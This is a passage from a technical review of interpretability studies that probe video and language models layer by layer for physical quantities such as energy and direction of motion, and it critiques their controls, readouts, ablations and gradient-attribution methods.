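The magnitude of the acceleration can also be decoded from early layers, and the researchers infer that the model doesn't need to compute velocity first. Their clips are weak evidence for this, because every ball in the acceleration set starts at rest. Its average speed over the clip is therefore half its acceleration times the duration, so a probe could predict the acceleration perfectly from average speed alone.

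Joseph and colleagues also tested CLEVRER, a set of videos in which several objects move and collide, with a separate probe for each of 48 object types. The rise occurs at about the same depth, but R² peaks at only about 0.35, so the results are stronger evidence for where the rise begins than for the encoder's ability to track each object's motion well.

#### How the readout changes the sharpness

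The score for direction jumps sharply only for some probes. Probes on activations averaged over all patches scored moderately in the early layers and improved gradually, while probes trained on individual patches of the 24-layer model improved abruptly between layers 7 and 8.

The two results are consistent if early layers hold fragments of information about direction in different patches. A probe on the average can combine these fragments in early layers, whereas many individual patches hold enough to decode direction only after the jump. Probes trained on one half of the picture also begin to work on the other half at the depth of the jump. So at least part of the onset consists of information spreading between patches.

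A more powerful readout can remove the onset. Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor network on the output of each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large and used its prediction errors to detect impossible events. Middle layers gave the best results, in line with the probe results. Probes had failed on the output of layer 0, but the predictor also did well there, probably because it learned the necessary processing itself.

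### Control tasks for the jump

A jump one third of the way through the layers would mean little if every task had one, so Joseph and colleagues also trained linear probes for four other tasks at every layer of V-JEPA 2 Large. These tasks have real labels, unlike the random-label control tasks of Hewitt and Liang.

| Task | Jump at one third? |
|---|---|
| Counting objects in CLEVRER videos | No |
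| Classifying ImageNet photographs | No |
| Classifying actions in Something-Something-v2 videos | No |
| Telling shuffled videos from unshuffled ones | Yes |

The results for counting and photograph classification show that the jump doesn't come from a general improvement in the activations at that depth. The action task extends this to video labels. Joseph and colleagues argue that a probe can often classify these actions from single frames or brief movements, without following an object through the whole clip.

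That argument doesn't apply to every action in the set. Some classes differ mainly in direction, such as pushing something from left to right and pushing it from right to left. If direction becomes readable at the jump, accuracy on those classes should jump too. With 174 classes, gradual gains on the others could easily hide that jump. A separate curve for the directional classes would be a better control.

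The shuffled videos are the most informative case because detecting that frames are out of order requires no physics, yet probe accuracy on this task rises at the same depth as accuracy on impossible events. The controls therefore support a narrower description than the name "Physics Emergence Zone" suggests. Around this depth, information about the order of events across the clip becomes much easier to read from V-JEPA 2 Large's activations, which improves probe accuracy on tasks that depend on that information, whether or not they involve physics.

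### Later peaks in other video models

Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, compared more models but at fewer depths. They probed three generations of V-JEPA, two of VideoMAE, and LTX-Video, which generates videos by removing noise step by step. They recorded each model's activations at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its depth.

They used two benchmarks, IntPhys2 and Minimal Video Pairs (MVP). IntPhys2 groups its clips into scenes with two physically possible and two impossible versions. A probe gets a scene right only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which has a one in six chance of happening at random. MVP contains pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and a probe must get both right. Guessing independently on each video would succeed 25% of the time.

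With an MLP probe, V-JEPA 2 scored 16% (chance level) on IntPhys2 at a quarter of its depth and 54% at three quarters. This is compatible with the jump Joseph and colleagues saw at one third, although measurements at only four depths can't show where a jump occurs. On MVP, the score was already 52% at a quarter of the depth and rose to 86% at the last layer, so some of the information for this benchmark is available before one third.

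The table gives the depth at which each probe scored best on the largest version of each model. Each cell lists the linear, MLP and temporal attentive probes, in that order. The temporal attentive probe can track changes over time.

| Model | Blocks | Best depth on IntPhys2 | Best depth on MVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 32 | 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.75, 1.00, 0.75 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 40 | 1.00, 0.75, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
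| V-JEPA 2.1 | 48 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.79 | 0.79, 0.79, 1.00 |
| VideoMAE | 32 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 40 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.75 |
| LTX-Video | 48 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

None of the 36 best scores comes from a quarter of the way through, so the finding that early layers are weakest looks solid, but the exact position of the best layer looks uncertain. The IntPhys2 test set has only 51 scenes, so sampling alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of 7 points. The spreads that Punzo and colleagues report leave out this sampling error, because they come from training each probe with three random seeds. Even so, the spread for V-JEPA 2 with the attentive probe is 11.8 points. For V-JEPA 2.1 with the same probe, their single-seed control results list the best depth as 1.00 on IntPhys2 and 0.79 on MVP, the reverse of the values in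 the table.

LTX-Video's activations depend on how much noise remains in the video as well as on depth. Punzo and colleagues tried ten noise levels at each of the four depths. The best scores came from the middle of the network, but at noise levels that ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 depending on the benchmark and probe. Taking the best of 40 combinations inflates the score more than taking the best of four depths.

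#### Controls at the best layer

Punzo and colleagues tested their probes on clips with shuffled frames and on clips that repeat one frame. On MVP, shuffling lowered the MLP scores by 25 to 48 points, and repeating a frame lowered them by 58 to 87 points. On IntPhys2, the effect of shuffling varied. For V-JEPA 2.1, it didn't change the scores of the linear or attentive probe, so these probes must have used cues that don't depend on frame order.

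They also retrained the attentive probes with random labels. Scores fell from 84–95% to 9–17% on MVP and from 43–78% to 8–20% on IntPhys2, so the probe's flexibility alone can't produce the original results.

These controls cover only the best layer for each probe, so they help validate the height of the curve there but not its shape. If Punzo and colleagues ran the shuffled clips at all four depths, they could see whether the rise after the first quarter depends on frame order, as the shuffled-video task in V-JEPA 2 suggests it might.

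### A curve that is almost flat

A smaller model gives a much less distinct profile. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) probed the 12-block VideoMAE-base using 360 labelled IntPhys videos. Alam mainly wanted to change the model's internal judgement of what is possible, and first measured a depth profile to choose a layer.

| Layer | Accuracy | Spread across folds (points) |
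|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.8% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 69.4% | 4.5 |
| 2 | 69.1% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 67.4% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 70.1% | 1.3 |
| 7 | 62.1% | 2.7 |
| 11 | 66.0% | 2.5 |

Layer 5 has the highest accuracy, but it leads layer 0 by only a third of a percentage point, which is one video if the cross-validation used the 288 training and validation videos. This peak is not distinguishable from the scores of the first few layers. The dip at layer 7 is large enough that it may be real.

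Alam considers the pattern consistent with the jump at one third of the depth and describes a broad early-to-middle region. But the nominal peak, layer 5, is the sixth of 12 blocks and so halfway through the model. The curve also has no onset, since accuracy is as high after the first block as anywhere else. Alam defines the emergence zone as all layers within 5 points of the best one. That rule should also include layers 2, 3 and 11 (the last layer), but the paper's table marks only layers 0, 1 and 5.

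Alam found that some probes learned the labels the wrong way round, attributes this to having fewer videos than coordinates, and reversed any probe with a validation accuracy below 50%. This correction can also inflate scores. Random guesses on 72 videos would average about 55% instead of 50%. If the correction also applied to the cross-validated scores, a probe that was right only 30% of the time would appear in the curve at 70%.

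IntPhys's matched videos, which are nearly identical but have opposite labels, may better explain the reversed probes. If one video is in the training set and its match is in the test set, the probe tends to mislabel the match, and accuracy can fall below chance. Alam balanced the folds by class but doesn't describe keeping matched videos together. Grouped folds would keep each pair together and might make the correction unnecessary.

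### Where the curves agree

The table below compares the main profiles. "Possible" stands for telling possible from impossible events.

| Study | Model | Quantity | Readout | Onset | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, August 2025 | Qwen3, 64 blocks | E | Best autoencoder feature | Towards the middle | Middle, then flat or slightly lower |
| Song and colleagues, revised | Qwen3-14B | T, V, L | 30 best coordinates | After the early blocks | Middle |
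| Song and colleagues, revised | Gemma 3, Ministral 3 | L | 30 best coordinates | Differs from Qwen3 | Differs from Qwen3 |
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Possible | Linear and attentive probes | About 0.33 | Middle third |
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Speed | Linear probe | First layers | No distinct peak reported |
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Direction | Linear probe | About 0.33 | Soon after the onset |
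| Punzo and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Possible (IntPhys2) | MLP probe | After 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Punzo and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Possible (MVP) | MLP probe | Above chance by 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Alam | VideoMAE-base | Possible | Linear probe | First layer | None distinguishable |

The best-supported similarity is that in the larger video models and in Qwen3, scores for quantities that depend on motion over time tend to be lower in the early blocks than in later ones. Speed and the small VideoMAE model are exceptions.

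Published results agree much less about what happens after the rise. In the two studies of V-JEPA 2, Joseph and colleagues found that scores decline towards the output, while Punzo and colleagues got their best result at the last layer in five of six combinations of benchmark and probe. Coarse sampling doesn't explain this difference, because a peak in the middle third should still have made the score at 50% depth higher than the score at 100%. But the studies used different benchmarks and different amounts of training data for the probes. Running both sets of videos through the same model, with the same probe at every layer, would show whether the decline comes from the model or from IntPhys.

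The Qwen3 and V-JEPA 2 curves are also less comparable than their similar shapes suggest. The Qwen3 curve shows how strongly single coordinates correlate with energy at one token, while the V-JEPA 2 curve shows how accurately a probe classifies an entire video. Neither group has measured the same quantity with the same readout in both kinds of model, so the similar middle peaks could have different causes.

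## What a peak in the middle layers does and does not show

Researchers usually take a peak in the middle of a depth profile to mean that early blocks assemble the input, middle blocks hold the concept, and late blocks prepare the output. Song and colleagues read their Qwen3 curves this way, suggesting that the middle layers encode the physical quantities and that the model may then combine this information with other features needed for the forecast.

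Other research gives the idea some support. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work that divides language models into stages. In one scheme, a model first joins word fragments into words, then builds features, then turns these into candidate next tokens, and finally suppresses whatever is irrelevant. The paper's own experiment shows that late blocks can make an answer harder to read out than it was earlier. Models completed short family stories that end with words like "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The researchers used the logit lens, which applies a model's output head (the part that turns the final vector into a prediction) to the vector after every block. In every model, some layer about two-thirds of the way through gave family words such as "daughter" a very high probability, and in almost every model that probability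 dipped in the last layers. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, reached up to 50% accuracy on ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last, where its top token was often a row of underscores.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) offers a tentative explanation for the peak in models that must infer a task from the prompt, as Qwen3 must infer the motion of the springs. According to the paper, the model has finished summarizing the context by the middle layers. In pretrained models, the layers that best fit this description are at 41% to 71% of the depth.

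If this account is true of energy, the curve should peak in the middle layers. But several other mechanisms produce the same curve, so researchers need further measurements to tell them apart.

### More readable does not mean more information

As Alain and Bengio explained for image classifiers, later layers can't contain more information than earlier ones. In a transformer, this holds for all the token positions taken together, so when a probe does better at a later layer, the information must have moved between positions or changed form.

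The movement of information between tokens matters for the KAIST study, which probes only the bar before x3, where attention has to bring in everything about the motion. If the model computed the kinetic energy T at an earlier token and later copied it to the bar, the curve at the bar would rise at the block that copied it. Probing the earlier tokens as well would reveal this, because T would be readable there in an earlier block.

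The way information is encoded can change at a single token. If a feed-forward step receives the velocity v and writes v², a linear probe for v² goes from useless to perfect, even though v already determined v². An MLP probe could have computed the square from v, so it would score about the same before and after. If the linear probe's score rises across layers while the MLP probe's stays flat, the likely cause is therefore a change in encoding.

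Results from linear and MLP probes can be hard to compare. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed a 12-layer vision transformer for the distance between the camera and the objects in a scene. The linear probe did best at layer 8, with an average error of 0.875 m, and the MLP probe did best at layer 6, with 0.92 m. The MLP had 257 times as many parameters and could represent anything the linear probe could, so its larger error probably comes from overfitting. Its error curve therefore can't be used to measure how much information each layer contains. A linear probe's score is only a lower bound on that amount, as Rai and Ganguly note. The vision study also ran the linear probe on a network with random weights. The error there was about 1.1 m at every layer, so the architecture alone didn't produce the dip in the trained network's error curve.

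### Dilution in a growing stream

The fall after the peak may simply be due to other content growing while the quantity stays the same. If a coordinate contains the quantity q plus unrelated content, each with a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with q is 1/√2, or 0.71.

In GPT-2 XL, an older language model from OpenAI with 48 blocks, the length of the residual-stream vector grows by about 4.5% per block through most of the network. If the unrelated content grows at this rate and no block touches q, the correlation n blocks later is:

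1 / √(1 + 1.045²ⁿ)

| Blocks later | Standard deviation of the other content | Correlation with q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 2.41 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 3.75 | 0.26 |

After 20 blocks, the correlation has almost halved, although no block has erased q. A probe on the whole vector may lose little or no accuracy. If a second coordinate contains the same unrelated content without q, subtracting it from the first recovers q exactly at every depth. Even if every coordinate had its own independent noise, a probe could average most of it away. In the earlier example of a signal spread over 5,120 coordinates, the correlation along the best direction would fall only from 0.98 to 0.90.

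The reason for the growth isn't certain. One explanation is that each block reads a normalized copy of the stream, meaning the vector divided by its own size. To delete an old signal, a block would have to write the signal's exact negative, but the normalized copy doesn't contain the signal's actual size. Writing new content on a slightly larger scale is easier. Dilution would then affect the model as well as the researcher, since later blocks receive q as a smaller share of their input, though they could compensate with larger weights.

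The rate of growth differs between models, and in some models the stream shrinks over part of the depth. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found growth in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could measure the rate for Qwen3-14B on strings of digits directly from the recordings.

They can also test for dilution with the same data, by plotting the slope of the coordinate against q:

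slope = covariance of the coordinate and q / variance of q

In the example, the slope stays at 1 while the correlation falls. If a later block had erased q, the slope would have fallen to zero. The KAIST study provides some evidence that dilution isn't the only cause of the decline. Growing content should weaken all correlations, but the curve for the position x3 is roughly flat. Dilution could still explain the decline for energy if the later blocks keep rewriting x3, which is needed for the forecast, but don't rewrite the energy.

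### A change of axes can look like a sudden decision

A readout with fixed axes can miss information that is present in another format. The jet classifier shows this unusually clearly. At each depth, Rai and Ganguly applied its output head to the average particle vector and trained a new linear probe to separate top jets from the rest. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top jet gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other jet, which is 0.5 for guessing.

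| Depth | Output head | Probe trained at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first block | 0.575 | 0.918 |
| Particle block 1 | 0.366 | 0.971 |
| Particle block 2 | 0.541 | 0.974 |
| Particle block 3 | 0.801 | 0.976 |
| Particle block 4 | 0.111 | 0.977 |
| Classification block 1 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Classification block 2 | 0.979 | 0.978 |

Trained probes separate the classes almost as well after the first particle block as at the end. The output head's AUC jumps by 0.862 in the first classification block, but this does not show that the model makes its decision there. Even the head's AUC of 0.111 reflects information about the classes, because the head is ranking the jets mostly the wrong way round, and reversing its output would give 0.889.

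Rai and Ganguly call the jump a basis rotation because they think the classification block turns the signal towards the direction that the head reads. That may be too specific. The head normally receives the output of the classification blocks and never an average of particle vectors, so it was bound to be unreliable on such averages. The experiment shows that the signal's format changed, but not that the change was a rotation.

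Single-coordinate correlations have the same weakness, since they also measure the signal along fixed axes. A peak in Qwen3 could therefore mark the blocks where the energy signal happens to line up with a few coordinates. To test this, researchers can train a probe at block 20 and apply it unchanged at block 28. If that probe fails but a new one trained at block 28 succeeds, the information is still present but encoded differently.

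### Middle layers do well on unrelated tasks

A peak for energy is less remarkable if the same layers are best for almost everything. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the output of every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The effect also appeared in Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

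Similar peaks appear in studies of audio and brain recordings. *Listening Forward* (2026) probed audio encoders of three sizes for sound classification and found that performance peaked at roughly half the depth of each, then declined steadily. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes several studies that used language-model activations to predict brain recordings, in which intermediate layers also tended to do best. A peak in the middle layers therefore does not by itself show that those layers specialize in the quantity being predicted.

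The best depth also varies by model family. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 24 text-classification tasks. The best layers were at about 70% of the depth in Qwen3 models and near 50% in Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Song and colleagues' energy curves also differ between Qwen3 and Gemma 3. This could be a general difference between the families, unrelated to physics, although the text tasks used averages over tokens and a different kind of readout.

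#### Evidence for a dip in the middle

The generic peak in the middle layers isn't universal. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that scores for classification, retrieval and text similarity improved in the early layers, fell at 40% to 60% of the depth and recovered later, usually peaking in the last few layers. In the layers where scores fell, it was also harder for a probe to identify the input token at each position.

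The findings of Rizwan and colleagues are difficult to reconcile with the other results. Skean and colleagues associate the best layers with a compressed region, where the vectors of a prompt's tokens spread over relatively few directions, but Rizwan and colleagues find poor performance in and just after the same kind of region. They also tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, which are closely related to the models in which Odonnat and colleagues got the best results from layers near the middle.

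The treatment of special tokens may explain part of the conflict. Before averaging, Odonnat and colleagues removed special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. Rizwan and colleagues average over all the tokens in the input, which may include that marker. In GPT-2 XL, the vector at the first position grows quickly in the early blocks and becomes far longer than the others. Including such a vector would make all the averages point in nearly the same direction and hide the differences between texts. But this effect couldn't explain the result for identifying individual tokens, because that probe uses no averaging.

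#### Comparing energy with quantities of similar difficulty

Generic curves vary too much for researchers to subtract a published one from their own, so they need comparison quantities from the same model, prompts and token position. The position x3 is a weak comparison for energy because the prompt contains its recent values, so the model has little to compute.

Better comparison quantities would take similar computation to T but have no special role in the physics. For the three masses, one could use the difference between two squared velocities, or the product of one mass's current position and another's position ten steps earlier. These quantities should vary about as smoothly as T and be about as predictable from the input. If they all peak in the same blocks as T, the peak is common to quantities that the model can derive from the history. A peak there for T alone would be evidence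 about energy in particular.

### Peaks created by the readout

The location of the peak also depends on how researchers read the activations. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, located the best layer in 617 combinations of text model, dataset, readout and probe. When they averaged over tokens, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61.1% of cases. When they used a single summary token, usually at the start of the text, it was in the last third in 66.8% of cases.

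These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the researchers averaged over tokens only in classification tasks, which tend to peak earlier anyway. In their tables, 88 of the 144 classification curves with averaging (61%) peaked in the first third of the depth, against 33 of the 143 without it (23%). The effect is clearest in one group of sentence-embedding models, where the median peak on classification tasks was at 8% of the depth with averaging and at 83% when the researchers read the last token.

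The exact location of the peak may also mean very little if the curve is flat. When small text-generating models answered multiple-choice questions with one of the readouts, the best layer was in the first third in only 46% of the 24 cases, but in all 24, some layer in the first third scored within one percentage point of the best.

Probe accuracy also depends on where in a block the activations are recorded. Odonnat and colleagues recorded them at eight points in each block. Compared with the final residual stream, the raw stream at 60% depth improved accuracy by only 0.5 points on average across the nine language models, and in the smallest Llama 3 model it was 1.1 points worse. The normalized copy that enters the feed-forward step at the same depth improved accuracy by 2.4 points. The point within the block explains only part of this gain. In all but one model, picking the best point in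 the final block helped no more than picking the best layer of the raw stream, and picking both together helped more than either. Song and colleagues analyse the raw stream, and repeating their analysis on the normalized copy would take little extra work.

Probing only every fourth block leaves a peak's position uncertain by several blocks. A fixed ridge penalty has less effect where activations are larger, so when activations grow with depth, it tends to shift the peak towards the output.

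### Neighbouring blocks are not independent observations

Each block receives the stream from the block before and only adds to it, so a smooth hump across ten blocks does not amount to ten independent measurements. Fernando and Guitchounts recorded the stream in Llama 3.1 8B before every attention and feed-forward step for 1,000 texts. The typical correlation between a coordinate's values at consecutive recording points was above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and it rose with depth.

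High correlations with a physical quantity therefore carry over from one block to the next. If a coordinate correlates with T at 0.70 and with its own value one block later at 0.95, its correlation with T in the next block can't be lower than 0.44. If the newly added content is uncorrelated with T, the correlation will be 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.67. After five such blocks, it will still be 0.54.

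Chance correlations also carry over between nearby blocks. A coordinate that happens to match the energies of 20 trajectories at block 20 will still match them fairly well at block 22, so chance alone can produce a smooth peak. To test the shape of a curve, researchers can summarize it in one number, such as the average score in the middle third minus the average in the other two, and recompute that number each time they shuffle the energies between trajectories. This test would treat the 11 blocks that Song and colleagues sampled as one curve rather than as 11 separate confirmations.

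Inheritance also makes abrupt changes more informative. If a coordinate's correlation drops sharply from one block to the next, the second block must have added a lot of new content to that coordinate, and researchers can directly examine what that block added.

### Where a quantity is computed, readable and read

Saying that energy is "in the middle layers" could mean that those layers compute it, that a probe reads it best there, or that those layers take it from the residual stream and use it. Each of these can happen in different layers, so each needs its own measurement.

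The peak of a held-out probe score identifies only where the quantity is most readable. To find where the model computes it, the gain from each block is more useful:

gain of block l = score after block l − score before block l

The following figures are invented for a model with eight blocks.

| Block | R² after the block | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
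| 4 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.74 | −0.04 |
| 8 | 0.66 | −0.08 |

The probe's score peaks after block 6, but most of its increase occurs across blocks 3 and 4. A peak marks where the score stops rising and starts to fall, so it is a poor place to look for the computation.

Measuring the gain separately for the attention and feed-forward steps further narrows the possible explanations. A feed-forward step processes each token position separately, so it can't bring in information from other positions. If the linear score rises across this step, the step has changed the form of information already at that position, for example by squaring a velocity. A rise across an attention step may mean that the quantity was already computed at another token and copied from there, which researchers can check by probing the other tokens just before that step.

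Probe accuracy can also rise because a block removes noise that obscured the quantity. To rule this out, researchers can predict the quantity from the incoming residual stream, subtract the prediction from the true value, and test whether the vector the block adds to the stream predicts the remainder. If it does, the block has added new information about the quantity at that position.

No probe can find where the model reads the quantity, because that depends on what later blocks do. Researchers have to change the activations. Curth and colleagues did this for their family stories with a method called causal patching. They changed one relationship word in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the model gave a different answer. They then ran the changed story again, but at one token and one layer they replaced the vector with the one from the original story. They measured how far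 this brought back the original answer:

recovery = (D after patching − D for the changed story) / (D for the original story − D for the changed story)

Here D is the output head's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one. If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed story and 1 after patching, recovery is 3/6, or 50%.

Patching the changed word works only until the relevant information has reached later tokens, and patching the last token works only once that information has arrived there. The model moves and combines the information in the layers between these two points. Curth and colleagues found that this generally took more layers when the story contained a longer chain of relationships. However, patching replaces the whole vector, so it can't isolate the effect of a single quantity such as energy.

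### What a well-controlled peak supports

Suppose researchers train a linear probe on the whole vector at every block, test it on new trajectories, and find that the middle blocks score higher than the others by more than shuffled energies would produce. Suppose also that neither an untrained network nor comparison quantities of similar difficulty show this peak. The researchers can then say that in this model, on these prompts and at this token, a linear probe can read energy most easily from the middle blocks, and that this isn't just a general property of those blocks.

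A peak in the middle layers would show something about how the model organizes its activations and suggest where to intervene first. It would not show that the middle blocks compute the quantity, that later blocks discard it, or that the forecast depends on it.

The published curves for Qwen3 show only how individual coordinates of the raw residual stream correlate with T, V and L. They don't establish whether the energy signal becomes easier to read overall or only more concentrated in a few coordinates, or whether other quantities of similar difficulty would give the same curve.

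## Removing features and tracing gradients to test for use

Song and colleagues have tested in two ways whether Qwen3's forecasts depend on energy. In 2025 they deleted the features that correlated most with energy. Their revised study replaced this test with one based on gradients, which estimate the effect of a small change without making it. An older study of much smaller transformers sets a more demanding standard.

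### Setting energy features to zero

Ablation means deleting part of a network's activations to see how its performance suffers. In the August 2025 version, Song and colleagues picked the four blocks where sparse-autoencoder features correlated most strongly with the total energy E. In those blocks, they set the top 1% of energy-correlated features (about 100 of the 10,240 in each block) to zero, and the forecast error rose.

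The paper doesn't report a comparison with removing equally active random features, so the result is hard to interpret. Removing any 100 features changes the vector that later blocks receive. Numerical forecasts are easy to disturb, since one wrong digit in the first decimal place moves a position by at least 0.1.

Picking features by their correlation with E tends to pick the ones that are active most often. Suppose the 20 trajectories have evenly spaced energies. A feature that is active in only one trajectory can't correlate with E at more than about 0.38, while a feature that is active in the ten highest-energy trajectories can reach 0.94. The top 1% will therefore contain many frequently active features, and deleting them removes more of the vector than deleting rarely active ones. If 100 features are always active at a value of 2 and write along perpendicular directions of length 1,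 deleting them removes a vector of length 20. If each is active only 5% of the time, about five are active at once, and deleting them removes a vector of length 4.5. The first deletion would probably do more damage even if neither set were related to energy.

For a fair comparison, researchers would match each deleted energy feature with a random feature from the same block that is active about as often and as strongly. They would repeat the random draw many times and check whether deleting the energy features raises the error more than deleting the random features does in nearly all of the draws.

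Liao and Cao report an autoencoder feature that correlated at 0.84 with the conserved quantity, in a network trained on a task that rewards using that quantity. Ablating the feature had 7 times the effect of a random control. Such a ratio is most convincing when the random features are as active as the chosen one.

Two other details of an ablation affect the result:

- Zero may be an unnatural value. If a feature normally varies between 3 and 5 as the energy changes, setting it to zero doesn't tell the model that the energy is low. It gives later blocks an input unlike anything they normally receive. Replacing the feature with its average removes the information about energy but keeps the usual level.
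- An autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly. If researchers feed its output back into the model, the error can rise before they delete anything, so the baseline should be a forecast made from the full reconstruction.

Even a well-controlled ablation would show only that the forecast depends on those features. They may correlate with E across trajectories but encode the size of the swing or something else that differs between prompts. A specific, predicted change in the output is better evidence than a rise in error, because random damage is unlikely to produce it. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports such changes in Llama 3 70B, where manipulating features that resembled the error signals of a reinforcement-learning algorithm changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

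The revised KAIST study drops the ablation. It relies mainly on raw activations, partly because small reconstruction errors can change the numbers the model writes. That is also a good reason to be cautious about the earlier result.

### Gradient attribution, step by step

Song and colleagues ask whether the coordinates that correlate most with energy also matter most to the forecast. They considered steering the model instead, which means adding a direction to its activations and watching the output change. They decided against it because physical quantities are continuous, unlike most concepts that researchers steer in text, and they saw no clear way to construct a suitable direction.

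To measure how much a coordinate matters, they start from the digits that the model writes for x3. They add up the log-probabilities of these digits, leaving out the decimal point, and call the sum S. The gradient of S with respect to a coordinate is the rate at which S changes as the coordinate changes. The attribution score is:

attribution = |gradient of S × value of the coordinate|

If a coordinate has a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, its attribution is 0.6. This estimates how much S would change if the coordinate were set to zero.

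The coordinates again come from the bar just before x3, which the later digits can still attend to. For each block and physical quantity, the analysis then goes as follows.

1. Rank the 5,120 coordinates by their absolute correlation with the quantity.
2. Split the ranking into groups of equal size and average the correlations in each group. The researchers try seven group sizes, from 1 to 64.
3. Take the median attribution in each group at every forecast step, then add these medians over the 32 steps and 20 trajectories.
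4. Drop the groups whose total attribution is above the 90th percentile for that block.
5. Fit a line through the remaining groups, with correlation on the horizontal axis and attribution on the vertical axis.

The line comes from the Theil–Sen method, which takes the median of the slopes between all pairs of points. A positive slope means groups with higher correlations tend to have higher attributions. The researchers fit separate lines for valid and failed forecasts, using Qwen3-14B with 512 steps of history.

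In valid forecasts, the largest positive slopes are in the middle blocks, where the correlations with energy are also highest. In failed forecasts, the slopes mostly stay near zero. The slopes for the position x3 and the velocity v3 are generally near zero in both valid and failed forecasts, although the slope for v3 fluctuates a lot in the lower blocks of valid ones. Song and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to the lack of coordinates that correlate strongly with v3, which makes the grouping of coordinates almost random.

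They conclude that the energy representations are "functionally relevant" to the forecast, while the activations merely reflect x3 and v3 from the input. The contrast with x3 is useful evidence because coordinates that correlate with x3 don't receive more attribution, so the method doesn't give a positive slope for every quantity the activations track. But the conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because of several features of the method.

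### What the slopes leave open

#### Gradients describe small changes

The gradient predicts the effect of a change accurately only when the change is very small. Suppose S varies with a coordinate h as −(h − 2)², and h = 2. The gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, but setting h to zero would lower S by 4. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) measures when first-order predictions of this kind are accurate for interventions on transformers, and notes that they are delicate in some settings. Song and colleagues could check their scores by changing a sample of coordinates and comparing the measured effects with the predicted ones.

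#### Confident predictions have small gradients

The gradients also depend on the probability the model assigns to the token. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it falls from 0.40 at p = 0.60 to 0.01 at p = 0.99.

In most failed forecasts, the model repeats the same digits. If it is very confident when it does this, all the attributions will be small, and so will the slope, even if correlation and attribution are as closely related as in valid runs. A rank correlation between the two would not depend on the overall size of the gradients, so it would compare valid and failed forecasts more fairly.

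A similar problem affects the comparison between blocks. After the last block, no attention steps remain, so the vector at the bar affects only the next token, usually an uninformative 0. In late blocks, only a few attention steps remain that can carry information from the bar to the informative digits. Attributions should therefore shrink in later blocks whatever the coordinates represent, which could produce part of the peak in the middle.

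Evidence from other models also weakens the case that the most readable blocks are the most influential. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports adding noise to each of the 30 blocks of WAN-1.3B, a video generator, on 180 physically plausible scenes. Noise in blocks 0 to 8 affected the model's measure of physical plausibility most, with a peak around blocks 3 to 5, though noise in later blocks also had an effect. Because noise disrupts everything in a block, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one physical quantity.

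#### Large activations can score high on both axes

Attribution is the gradient times the activation, so large activations receive high scores even where the gradient is ordinary. Large activations can also correlate strongly with a signal q, for example when each coordinate contains a different amount of q plus unrelated noise, where q and the noise each have a variance of 1.

| Amount of q | Correlation with q | Typical size of the activation |
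|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 2.24 |

If the gradient has the same size at every coordinate, attribution rises with correlation, giving a positive slope, even if the forecast hardly depends on q. For example, if two coordinates both equal q and have gradients of +1 and −1, changing q leaves S unchanged because the two effects cancel. Each coordinate still has an attribution of |q| because the absolute value is taken separately for each one.

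The near-zero slopes for x3 make it less likely that some coordinates are large and correlate with everything, but they don't rule out coordinates that are large because they carry a signal related to T or L. Researchers could test this by shuffling the gradients between coordinates, keeping the activations in place and recomputing the slope. Song and colleagues describe no such control for activation size, and no random baseline for the slopes. Shuffling the energies between trajectories would supply that baseline.

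Attribution also counts the part of an activation that never changes. If a coordinate equals 100 + 0.1q, with q near 1, and has a gradient of 0.01, its attribution is about 1, but the part that varies with q contributes only about 0.001. Correlation ignores the constant part, so subtracting each coordinate's average before multiplying by the gradient would make the two measures refer to the same signal.

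#### The strongest coordinates barely affect the slope

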